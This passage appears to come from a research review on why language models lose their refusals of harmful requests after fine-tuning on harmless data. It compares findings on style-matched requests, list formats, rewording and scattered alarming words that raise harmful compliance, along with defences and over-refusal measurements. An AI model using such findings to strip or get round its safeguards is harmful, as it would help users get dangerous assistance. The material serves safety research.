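Existing work covers parts of this test. When Maruyama and Pace scored harmful requests against Wang and colleagues' harmless versions with the same grammar, the AUC was near chance (0.5 to 0.7) in the untrained network and rose fairly steadily with training. Phrasing therefore can't be the whole explanation, but alarming words still could be, because replacing the harmful content also removes most of them. XSTest keeps alarming words in its harmless questions, but its harmful questions contain such words too, so it can't show whether a probe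 would detect harm in neutral language.

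## Why does fine-tuning on harmless data remove refusals if the cues are still there?

Fine-tuning on harmless data probably removes refusals by making a model more willing to answer in general. The model still seems to detect the cues in a request, but they lead to a refusal less often. The surface-cue account doesn't predict this because it covers which cues trigger refusals but not how strongly they do so.

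The argument against the account's fourth prediction goes as follows.

1. A safety-trained model refuses a set of harmful requests.
2. After further training, testers give it exactly the same requests, so every cue is still present.
3. The new training data contain no harmful requests, and they don't teach the model that the cues are safe.
4. If cues decide whether the model refuses, it should therefore refuse about as often as before.
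5. In fact it refuses less often, and sometimes far less.

### The original finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for one pass through widely used collections of harmless examples. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5.

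| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training on each data set, so the second step of the argument holds. They suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

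The third step is less secure. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections, so some of their harmless requests probably contain alarming words, and the model learns to answer those. A few examples may even be harmful. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a guard model over a cleaned version of Alpaca, and it flagged 0.6% of the examples. Every request in the data also appears in the usual chat format, followed by an answer. If refusal depends partly on that format, or on the ordinary ways of asking for help that Xue and colleagues found among refusal triggers, then the model does learn from harmless data that some cues are safe.

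Narrower data make a cleaner test, since school mathematics problems rarely contain anything alarming. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models gave more harmful answers after training on mathematics, code or judging the sentiment of sentences, which supports the argument. But Wang, Hu and colleagues found almost no damage from such data. After training on 1,000 mathematics problems, a small Llama 3.2 model still refused 97% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Models therefore lose refusals less consistently when trained on the data that best satisfy the third step.

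### Does the model still register the harm?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the change inside Llama-3-8B. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the prompt, and what they call a compliance direction, which separates harmful answers from refusals of the same prompts.

After fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful prompts scored much higher on the compliance direction from the middle layers onward, while their harmfulness scores barely changed. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separated. The researchers conclude that the model can still distinguish the two but has become more compliant overall. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the harm signal survived even when they trained models to accept harmful instructions.

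The rise in compliance mostly restates the behaviour, because a model about to answer will naturally have activations that resemble answering. The separation of the prompts is more informative. The two kinds of prompt came from different collections, so the harmfulness direction has the same weakness as the probes described earlier. That hardly matters here, because the model still has the information it previously used to refuse, whether its activations represent harm or only cues.

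In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied models that answer spoken questions. An encoder converts sound into features, which a language model then processes. Fine-tuning changes only the language model, so the encoder produces the same features for a harmful request before and after fine-tuning.

Training on randomly chosen spoken questions raised harmful compliance in Audio Flamingo 3 from 8% to between 14% and 25%, depending on the amount of data. In Qwen2.5-Omni it rose from 0.2% to between 5% and 12%. Kimi-Audio's rate changed erratically, falling from 5% to 3% with half of the data but rising to 33% with three quarters. In a further test with selected questions, the refusal signal collapsed in the late layers of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni.

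Roh and colleagues describe this as recognition without refusal, but their evidence for the loss of refusal is better than their evidence for recognition. A frozen encoder guarantees that the language model receives the same information, but the language model still has to detect whether the words are harmful, and fine-tuning did change the language model. The evidence for the refusal signal is also limited, because the researchers found the signal by comparing requests that the original model refused with those it answered, and Audio Flamingo 3 answered only 40 requests and Qwen2.5-Omni only one.

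They also state, citing Qi and colleagues among others, that text models that stop refusing harmful requests also stop detecting them. But Qi and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, and the results in *DataShield* suggest the opposite.

Fine-tuning can disturb the internal signals themselves, at least when the data are harmful. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and found that the directions linked to refusal shifted and that harmful requests activated the original ones less strongly. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning turned harmfulness directions by 54 degrees on average, leaving a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the originals. The signal therefore changed a good deal but did not disappear. These results may not carry over to harmless data, because fine-tuning on harmful examples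 directly trains a model to change how it handles harmful requests.

### The routing explanation

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model learns to represent harm during pretraining, and that safety training teaches its late layers to route that representation to a refusal. In their account, fine-tuning then disrupts the route but leaves the representation mostly intact.

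Fine-tuning versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on just 100 Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance from at most 7% to between 60% and 86%. The highest rate, 85.7%, came from a Llama model that had answered none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning because of extra safety training.

Part of their evidence concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights can affect the model's behaviour. For each of 100 inputs, they computed the gradient g of the log probability of the desired response, and then averaged the products:

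F = mean of g gᵀ

F is an estimate of the Fisher information matrix, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the sharpness. Moving the weights a small distance d in the most sensitive direction changes the model's behaviour by about ½λd². If λ grows 11-fold, the same small move has 11 times the effect.

After fine-tuning, sharpness in one part of the final layer rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals of harmful prompts, but only 1.2 for correct answers to science questions in a comparison model. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal depends on an especially fragile route near the output.

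However, the rise in sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. In a very simple model, like the one in the "exploit" example, the gradient is proportional to the model's error. For a harmful prompt the error is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusal, so λ is proportional to (1 − p)². A fall in p from 90% to 67% would then raise λ about 11-fold, even if the route were no more fragile. Science answers deteriorated less than refusals did, so their sharpness should also rise less. This objection doesn't explain why sharpness rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones, so the location of the change is still informative.

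Safety training had already made sharpness roughly 100 times lower in most layers before fine-tuning began. If low sharpness protects a behaviour, refusals should have been robust at that point, but fine-tuning on harmless data still removed them.

### Copying activations between models

Guo and colleagues also used activation patching, which tests for a causal role by copying activations from one model into another. They gave the same harmful prompt to the safety-trained model and the fine-tuned one. At a single layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at the point where the reply begins with those of the safety-trained model. They measured the effect on the margin

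m = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token)

Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safety-trained model's margin. This result isn't decisive, because a model converts those activations almost directly into scores for the next token. Copying them is nearly the same as copying the first word of the reply, so we would expect a figure close to 100%.

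The smaller effect at earlier layers is more informative. When the researchers copied the safety-trained model's activations into the fine-tuned model partway through, the remaining layers still tended to undo the refusal, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed those layers. This is uncertain, though, because they copied activations at only one token, so the later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's activations for the rest of the prompt.

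A simpler measurement supports the routing explanation better. Guo and colleagues decoded each layer's activations into next-token predictions. Fine-tuning had not erased the tendency to refuse, since refusal tokens still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but compliance tokens gained strength earlier and ended up stronger.

### How easily do refusals come back?

Refusals returned quickly in the same study. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance down to 0%, and after training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a stock apology, which doesn't change the weights, also cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues argue that an apology contains no information about what is harmful, so the model must have kept that information.

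This is plausible, but a reply that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the request was. A harmful-compliance rate of 0% could also come from a model that refuses harmless requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed refusal, and it then refused all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and all 200 harmless requests in another test. Guo and colleagues tested their repaired models on general knowledge and reading questions, which might not reveal over-refusal.

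Interpreting quick relearning also requires a comparison with a model that has had no safety training. If that model could learn to refuse from ten examples too, we could infer little from the speed of recovery about what the fine-tuned model had kept.

Safety examples were less effective when Qi and colleagues mixed them into the harmless data instead of adding them afterwards. Mixing in 250 to 1,000 of them lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-compliance rate after training on Alpaca from 31.8% to about 20–22%, which was still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

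### How large is the loss?

Wang, Hu and colleagues call the damage from ordinary harmless data comparatively modest. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 cleaned Alpaca examples, then used Gemini 3 Flash to score the models' responses to AdvBench from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. The average scores were between 1.00 and 1.13. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, for which Guo and colleagues report 75% harmful compliance after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

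Most of this disagreement seems to come from differences in training method. Guo and colleagues' largest figures are for full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the model's size.

All the results in the table are for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ordinary Alpaca examples and tested on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues introduced.

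| Study | Method | Training examples | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Full | 100 | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA | 100 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | LoRA | 1,000 | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA | 5,000 | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | LoRA | 10,000 | 7.9% | 34.5% |

With LoRA and no more than 1,000 examples, harmful compliance did not rise on this test. With several thousand examples, it rose a great deal. The modest and alarming results are compatible because they describe different amounts of change to the model. But LoRA does not fully protect a model, even with small data sets. In one of Guo and colleagues' Llama models with extra safety training, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 24.5% after 100 examples.

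Their full fine-tuning was also fairly aggressive, with a learning rate 2.5 times the officially recommended one used for Llama 2 by Qi and colleagues, who had found that higher rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples. After 5,000 it was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and few developers would release such a model. But general damage can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 5 points on MMLU while its harmful-compliance rate rose from 7% to 64%.

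Larger models also appear to be affected. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, after one pass of LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.22. The only closed commercial model in these studies is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is unclear how well current ones would keep refusing harmful requests after such fine-tuning.

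### How tests and judges change the result

The measured effect also depends on which harmful requests are used for testing. In the 1,000-example run in the table, the harmful-compliance rate fell slightly on HEx-PHI but rose from 11% to 26% on another benchmark, DirectHarm4. Wang, Hu and colleagues' lowest scores for the Llama models come from AdvBench, whose requests are unusually blatant and may be the last a weakened model would answer.

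Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examined these choices in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* by training four models with LoRA on five harmless data sets and testing them on 1,840 harmful questions from several benchmarks. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. A developer who trained until the model performed best on its task would usually have stopped near that point.

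After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of questions with plainly harmful intent.

The judge can also label harmless replies as unsafe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often replied to harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, and the measured harmful-compliance rate rose from 27% to 49%. A single letter gives no harmful help. The model had lost its ability to respond properly, and the judge's labels made this look like a loss of safety. *DataShield* uses the same judge, but its models were trained on open-ended instructions, where this problem is less likely.

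### Would a model that judged intent keep its refusals?

Probably not. In an invented example, refusals depend on a single internal signal s, which is 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones:

log(odds of refusal) = b + w·s

Here w is the weight on the signal s, and b is the model's general tendency to refuse. Suppose w is 2 and b starts at −3. A developer then trains the model to answer harmless requests. Each example lowers b in proportion to p, the model's probability of refusing it, and lowers w in proportion to p × s. Since s is 0 for every harmless request, w does not change.

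| General tendency b | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (before) | 95% | 5% |
| −6 | 50% | 0.2% |
| −8 | 12% | 0.03% |

At the end, the signal still separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly and its weight hasn't changed, but the model has lost most of its refusals. *DataShield* reports roughly this pattern. The calculation is the same whether s is a count of alarming words or an excellent judgement of what the person wants.

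In a real network, weights serve many purposes at once, so training on harmless requests can also alter s and w. Training also changes b less as the model stops refusing harmless requests, which is one reason some harmless examples may do more damage than others. But these complications would affect both a model that judged intent and one that responded to cues. The loss of refusals is about equally likely in both cases, so it is not evidence for or against the surface-cue account.

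The loss of refusals can look like evidence for the account because researchers often describe safety training as superficial. Qi and colleagues, for instance, suggest that it makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations of this kind. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of a response, depend on a small share of the weights, or be easy to undo because pretraining used much more data.

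According to these explanations, safety training changes only a small part of the model or its output. They don't address which features of a request trigger a refusal. A model could judge intent very well and still lose its refusals when fine-tuning alters a few weights, while a model that refuses based on a crude list of words could keep refusing however much it is fine-tuned.

The fourth prediction assumes that further training leaves the learned response in place, and that assumption seems to be wrong. A full explanation of refusal therefore has to cover what maintains the response as well as what triggers it. General compliance, disrupted routing and forgetting could each explain the loss of refusals, but they overlap too much for existing experiments to separate them clearly.

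Harmless fine-tuning may also remove refusals most easily where the wording cues are weakest. Qi and colleagues found that it consistently affected requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning the most. The first three resemble subjects on which past-tense rewording worked especially well for Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who suspected that such requests contain fewer conspicuous words. If so, these requests would trigger refusal more weakly, and a general rise in compliance would overcome those refusals first. Qi and colleagues suggest instead that safety data or pretraining data may cover the categories unevenly, which would fit the same pattern.

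Harmless fine-tuning could help test the account indirectly. In Kwon's main experiment, the model refused every harmful request, so the experiment could not show whether alarming words contributed to those refusals. A small amount of harmless fine-tuning might bring the refusal rate below 100%. If it mainly lowered the model's general tendency to refuse, comparing harmful requests with and without alarming words would show how much the words had contributed.

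## Does the wording of fine-tuning data affect how much safety is lost?

The wording and format of harmless fine-tuning data can greatly affect how much safety a model loses. This effect is the best defense of the surface-cue account against the problem of harmless fine-tuning. Some harmless examples pair cues found in harmful requests with helpful answers, so a model trained on them may stop refusing harmful requests that contain those cues.

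If this is right, fine-tuning on harmless data should weaken refusals more when the data share more cues with harmful requests. Refusals should also weaken most for harmful requests that contain those shared cues. This second result would be stronger evidence, because a general rise in compliance would weaken refusals of every kind.

### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their resemblance to ten harmful requests with harmful answers. One ranking compared the model's activations at the end of each answer. Another compared gradients. If training takes a small step of size η on an example z, the loss on a different example z′ changes by about

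ℓ(z′) before − ℓ(z′) after ≈ η · g(z) · g(z′)

where g is the gradient for each example. A harmless example whose gradient points the same way as a harmful one's therefore also makes the harmful answer more likely. The gradient ranking also favoured examples whose gradients differed from those of refusals.

They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B chat model on 100 examples at a time. The table shows harmful compliance on AdvBench, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

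| Training examples | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random, from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| Most similar to harmful ones, by activations | 71.0% |
| Highest-ranked by gradients | 66.5% |
| Lowest-ranked by gradients | 3.8% |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| Random mathematics | 56.3% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

Fine-tuning on the 100 examples that most resembled harmful ones reduced safety about as much as fine-tuning on openly harmful data. The top choices from Alpaca were all lists or bullet points when resemblance was measured by activations. When it was measured by gradients, they were more varied but included many lists and math problems.

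The last row best isolates the effect of format, since the requests and the substance of the answers stayed the same. However, it tests the format of answers, whereas a surface cue is a feature of a request. He et al. suggest that the list format may reduce safety by making replies begin with the first item of a list instead of an apology. If so, a model that judged intent perfectly would be just as vulnerable. The mathematics result is also hard for the surface-cue account to explain, because school mathematics shares little vocabulary or subject matter with harmful requests.

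Resemblance to harmful examples was also a poor predictor of lost safety by itself. When He and colleagues used gradients to rank examples by this resemblance, without the comparison to refusals, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked (53% against 47%). In Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did far more damage (48% against 5%). An example's effect on refusals seems to have mattered at least as much as its resemblance to harmful data, which fits a general rise in compliance better than it fits shared cues.

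The selected examples have done less damage to newer models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 of them with LoRA. Its average harmfulness score on AdvBench was 1.59 on the scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 1.04 and 1.00. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had refused only 2% of the selected examples, so whatever they share with harmful requests mostly doesn't trigger refusal in that model, although they were originally selected for Llama 2.

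Researchers also disagree about which formats are dangerous. In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues scored each example by how far it would push the model towards compliance, and found that open-ended questions with longer answers did the most damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) proposes that the worst examples are outliers, unlike the safe data an aligned model handles well. Its original outlier score was biased by example length. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* similarly warns that gradient scores favour short answers unless researchers normalise them, as He and colleagues did. Some of this disagreement may therefore come from the scoring methods.

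### Data that resemble the original safety training

If a model learns to refuse requests that contain certain cues, later fine-tuning on data with those cues should undo the most safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, but they varied the safety data instead of the later data. They trained a Llama 2 model with no prior safety training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For the refusals, they used the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random selection.

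With 5,000 safety examples, all three versions began with harmful-compliance rates of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.7% for the version with similar safety data, 41.3% for the random version and 39.7% for the dissimilar one. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the rates were 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%, in the same order. The gap on Alpaca widened to about 10 points when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

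The surface-cue account predicts the direction of these differences, but they are small compared with the total loss. Even with the least similar safety data, harmful compliance rose by 33 points on Alpaca, and greater similarity added only 5 more. The order was also less consistent with 1,000 safety examples, where the random version did worst on Alpaca, at 56.3%. The similarity measure covered whole examples, including the answers, so it doesn't isolate cues in the requests.

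Hsiung and colleagues also grouped Alpaca examples by similarity to one another, without comparing them to anything harmful. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from a group of list questions reduced safety more than fine-tuning on the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method selected. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model overfits to such uniform data. This would explain why lists reduce safety even without resembling harmful requests.

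### Does training on a style weaken refusals in that style?

The best evidence for the surface-cue account comes from *When Style Breaks Safety*, in which Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied requests for a particular style of answer, such as a list or a poem. Style is a different kind of cue from an alarming word, because people mostly ask for lists and poems for harmless reasons. But refusal training also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, so a model could learn that some features signal safety just as it learns that others signal danger. It is therefore reasonable to extend the account to both kinds of cue.

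They first examined 36 models without further training, using 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. GPT-4o removed the style wording from each request and left a short phrase naming the harmful aim. Thirty-two of the models complied more often with the full request than with the phrase. The increase was largest for Mistral models, and small or negative for Llama and Gemma models. It was not significantly related to a model's size or release date, though all the models date from early 2025 or before.

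Two further findings suggest that exposure to a style matters. The more attention weight a model placed on the style wording relative to the harmful aim, the larger its increase in harmful compliance tended to be (rank correlation 0.46). For the OLMo models, whose instruction data are public, the style wording that raised harmful compliance also appeared more often in those data. Both findings are correlations, and researchers disagree about how well attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

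The comparison has a weakness, since a model might respond safely to a bare phrase that doesn't ask for anything simply because it has no task to perform. In a smaller test, Xiao and colleagues added six styles to 50 harmful aims that they had checked by hand. Harmful compliance rose by an average of 29 percentage points for Shakespearean English, 13 for news stories and 10 for poems, but by only 1.5 for lists. So the list format, which features heavily in research on fine-tuning, hardly weakened refusals before any fine-tuning. The large effect of Shakespearean English could also reflect mismatched generalization, since safety data probably contain few requests in that style.

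The fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and made several versions of each, including one with the style wording removed, one that asked for a list and one that asked for a poem. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version, tested it on harmful requests in every style, and repeated each run three times.

Every version of the training data raised harmful compliance, most when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training data. Training on lists also weakened refusals of requests in other styles. A mixture of styles weakened safety least overall, and adding instructions without style wording reduced the effect of a single style. It made little difference whether the style wording came at the beginning or the end of the instruction.

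They then tested whether the model had learned the exact words or the style. After training on list requests, the model complied significantly more often with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was considerably smaller for harmful requests that shared only an opening word with the training requests and did not ask for a list. The model therefore seems to respond to the kind of answer requested, which is less superficial than a matching phrase but still doesn't indicate whether a request is harmful.

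### A defence that matches the style

If a style becomes a cue for answering, safety examples in the same style should prevent this. Xiao and colleagues propose a defence based on this idea, called SafeStyle, which adds 50 safety examples to the fine-tuning data and rewrites them to ask for the same style as the other examples.

The table shows how much harmful compliance changed, in percentage points, after Llama-3.1-8B trained on 10,000 harmless examples in one style. The harmful test requests used the same style.

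| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples prevented much of the loss, and matching their style to the fine-tuning data prevented the rest. Matching helped most with Shakespearean English, followed by legal documents and poems, and hardly at all with lists. If refusals depended only on a judgement of harm, the style of the safety examples should not have mattered this much.

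Matching made less difference with realistic data in varied styles. Training on Dolly without safety examples raised harmful compliance by 41.6 points. Compliance instead fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. Models trained with SafeStyle were about as good at the new style as those trained with other defences. However, Xiao and colleagues measured this with ordinary requests, so the results don't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful.

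The loss of safety sometimes spread beyond the style used in training. Training on news stories raised harmful compliance by 34 points for requests written as news stories but by only 0.8 points for the original requests. Training on legal documents raised it by 57 points for requests in that style and 52 points for the original requests. The news result fits the surface-cue account, while the legal result looks like a general loss of refusal. Xiao and colleagues don't explain why the two styles differ.

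### Alarming words, scattered or kept together

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues inserted one, two or four alarming words into ordinary Alpaca prompts, kept the original harmless answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. They put the words at the start of the prompt, at the end, or scattered through it. For each number of words, they used the same words in all three placements.

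Each cell of the table gives the share of the altered harmless prompts that the model refused before fine-tuning, followed by the model's harmful-compliance rate on AdvBench after fine-tuning.

| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% / 13% | 81% / 9% | 100% / 17% |
| At the end | 72% / 9% | 64% / 6% | 94% / 5% |
| Scattered | 33% / 11% | 43% / 32% | 91% / 69% |

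The most informative comparison is between prompts with four words added at the end and prompts with the same four words scattered through them. The model initially refused more than 90% of each set, and was then trained to answer them. After training, harmful compliance was 5% in one case and 69% in the other. If answering prompts that contain a cue simply taught the model that the cue was safe, the two rates should have been similar.

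Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcut learning. When the words always appear in the same place, the model can learn to ignore words there. This rule fits the training data and doesn't affect other refusals, because an ordinary harmful request doesn't end with a block of stray words. When the words are scattered, the model can't learn such a rule, so it has to become less inclined to refuse in general.

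An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose that

log(odds of refusal) = b + a + u·f

Here b is the model's general tendency to refuse, a is how strongly a prompt raises alarm, and f is 1 if the prompt has a block of words in the fixed place and 0 otherwise. At the start, b is −3 and u is 0. The value of a is 6 for a harmful request and 5.5 for a harmless prompt with the added words. Training has to lower the log odds of refusal for the harmless prompts by 5.5 to bring their refusal rate to 5%.

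| How training lowers refusal | Harmless prompts with the words refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92% | 95% |
| All through the position weight u | 5% | 95% |
| Half through u, half through b | 5% | 56% |
| All through the general tendency b | 5% | 8% |

All three outcomes fit the harmless prompts equally well, but their effects on harmful requests differ greatly. When the words were at the end, the model behaved as though training had changed almost nothing except u. When four words were scattered, f was no longer available, so training had to change b or the response to alarm more.

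The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If every training prompt has words at the end, f is always 1, and changing u fits the data as well as changing b. The result suggests that training tends to produce the narrower change, but it doesn't explain why. The scattered words also break up the sentences, so the model may have learned to answer garbled prompts. Scattering neutral words in the same way would test this, but the grid has no such condition.

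Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are reliable. The compliance rate counts any response without a stock refusal phrase, so some of the 69% may have been harmless or incoherent. In a smaller Llama model, the effect of scattered words partly faded as training continued, though it remained the largest.

Despite these problems, the scattered row gives the surface-cue account some support. As the number of alarming words grew from one to four, the model refused more of the prompts at first and lost more of its refusals later. Alarming words can therefore make harmless data more damaging if the model can't learn a simple rule for ignoring them.

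### Why do ordinary data do any damage?

Wording cues help explain why some harmless fine-tuning data reduce safety more than others, and sometimes which refusals weaken most. They explain much less about why ordinary data reduce safety at all, because most ordinary prompts contain few alarming words and models already answer them.

Fine-tuning still weakens safety when the most dangerous examples are avoided. Guo and colleagues found that even the 100 Alpaca examples ranked safest by He and colleagues' method raised harmful compliance to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Every style that Xiao and colleagues tried caused some loss of safety, and Hsiung and colleagues saw a large loss even when the safety data and the later fine-tuning data had little in common. A general rise in compliance, regardless of the cues in the data, would explain all of these results.

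The main exception is the set of lowest-ranked examples in He and colleagues' own experiment, which left Llama 2 with a harmful-compliance rate of only 3.8%. These examples may have done little damage because they lacked the wrong features, which would mean that harmless data without those features can be nearly safe. But the ranking chose them partly because their gradients resembled those of refusals, so they may instead have pushed the model towards refusing.

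## Can changing the training data stop cues from deciding?

Changing the training data can greatly reduce over-refusal, but there is much less evidence that it helps models refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. The surface-cue account predicts both improvements. If harmless examples contain the same cues as harmful ones, the cues should no longer trigger refusals, and the model should have to learn something that still works when the cues are missing.

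Xue and colleagues tried this with harmless requests built from refusal triggers. Two methods published in September 2026 go further. One changes the requests that a model trains on, and the other changes the refusals.

### Building harmless requests from high-scoring words

DeShortcut-Align begins by finding the words on which a model's refusals depend. Liu and colleagues take a harmful request x, the model's written reasoning c and its refusal y. They mask one token of the request at a time and measure how far this shifts the likelihood of the refusal:

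score(xᵢ) = | (1/n) Σ [ log π(yₜ | x with xᵢ masked, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ] |

Here n is the number of tokens in the refusal. If masking a word lowers the average log probability from −0.2 to −0.9, the word scores 0.7. The final score averages the results from three formats: the bare request, the request with chat markers, and the request with chat markers and standing instructions.

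A high score doesn't prove that a word is only a cue, because masking the main verb of a harmful request may also remove the harmful intent. The score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a word encourages or discourages refusal. Because c stays fixed, the reasoning may still contain the masked word. Liu and colleagues treat high-scoring words only as candidate cues.

GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that keeps up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer. A human expert checked a sample of these requests and judged 98.7% of them harmless. For supervised training, Liu and colleagues added 627 of the generated requests to 1,000 harmful ones. In reinforcement training, the model earns reward for helping with the harmless requests, so it can no longer succeed by refusing everything.

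To weaken the format cue, they train the model to give the same refusal when it can't attend to the chat template:

L = ℓ(refusal | request and template) + 0.5 · ℓ(refusal | request, template hidden)

This is the supervised version, which applies the second term only to harmful requests. Reinforcement training adds a similar term for responses that a judge rated highly.

The table shows results for the 7B model after reinforcement training. OKTest and FalseReject, like XSTest, contain harmless requests that sound harmful. For the three harmful sets, each cell gives the harmful-compliance rate first with the template, then without it.

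| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary training | DeShortcut-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (over-refusal) | 0% | 70% | 29% |
| OKTest (over-refusal) | 1% | 59% | 17% |
| FalseReject (over-refusal) | 4% | 94% | 47% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful) | 54.8% / 50.8% | 0% / 2.8% | 2.8% / 4.8% |
| StrongREJECT, reworded (harmful) | 64.9% / 65.5% | 0% / 6.8% | 1.4% / 6.0% |
| WildChat (harmful) | 41.1% / 48.1% | 0.3% / 10.3% | 4.6% / 8.9% |

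Average over-refusal fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, the relative cut of more than 58% that Liu and colleagues report. The relative cut was 52% for the 14B model and 45% for Qwen3-4B, both of which over-refused less to begin with. Only the results for supervised training of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B come from repeated training runs. Its over-refusal fell from 34.1% to 27.9%, a relative cut of 18%.

The template results are weaker than they look. In the 7B model, the average gap between harmful compliance with and without the template shrank from 6.5 points to 3.6, but only because compliance with the template rose from 0.1% to 2.9%. Compliance without the template stayed at 6.6%. Qwen3-4B did improve, with compliance without the template falling from 13.9% to 7.1%.

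### Which part of the method did the work?

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with each half of the method alone. The harmful-compliance rates here are averages over the three harmful sets.

| Reinforcement training | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance with template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| With the harmless requests only | 28.7% | 1.6% | 14.5% |
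| With the hidden template only | 70.0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| With both | 31.0% | 2.9% | 6.6% |

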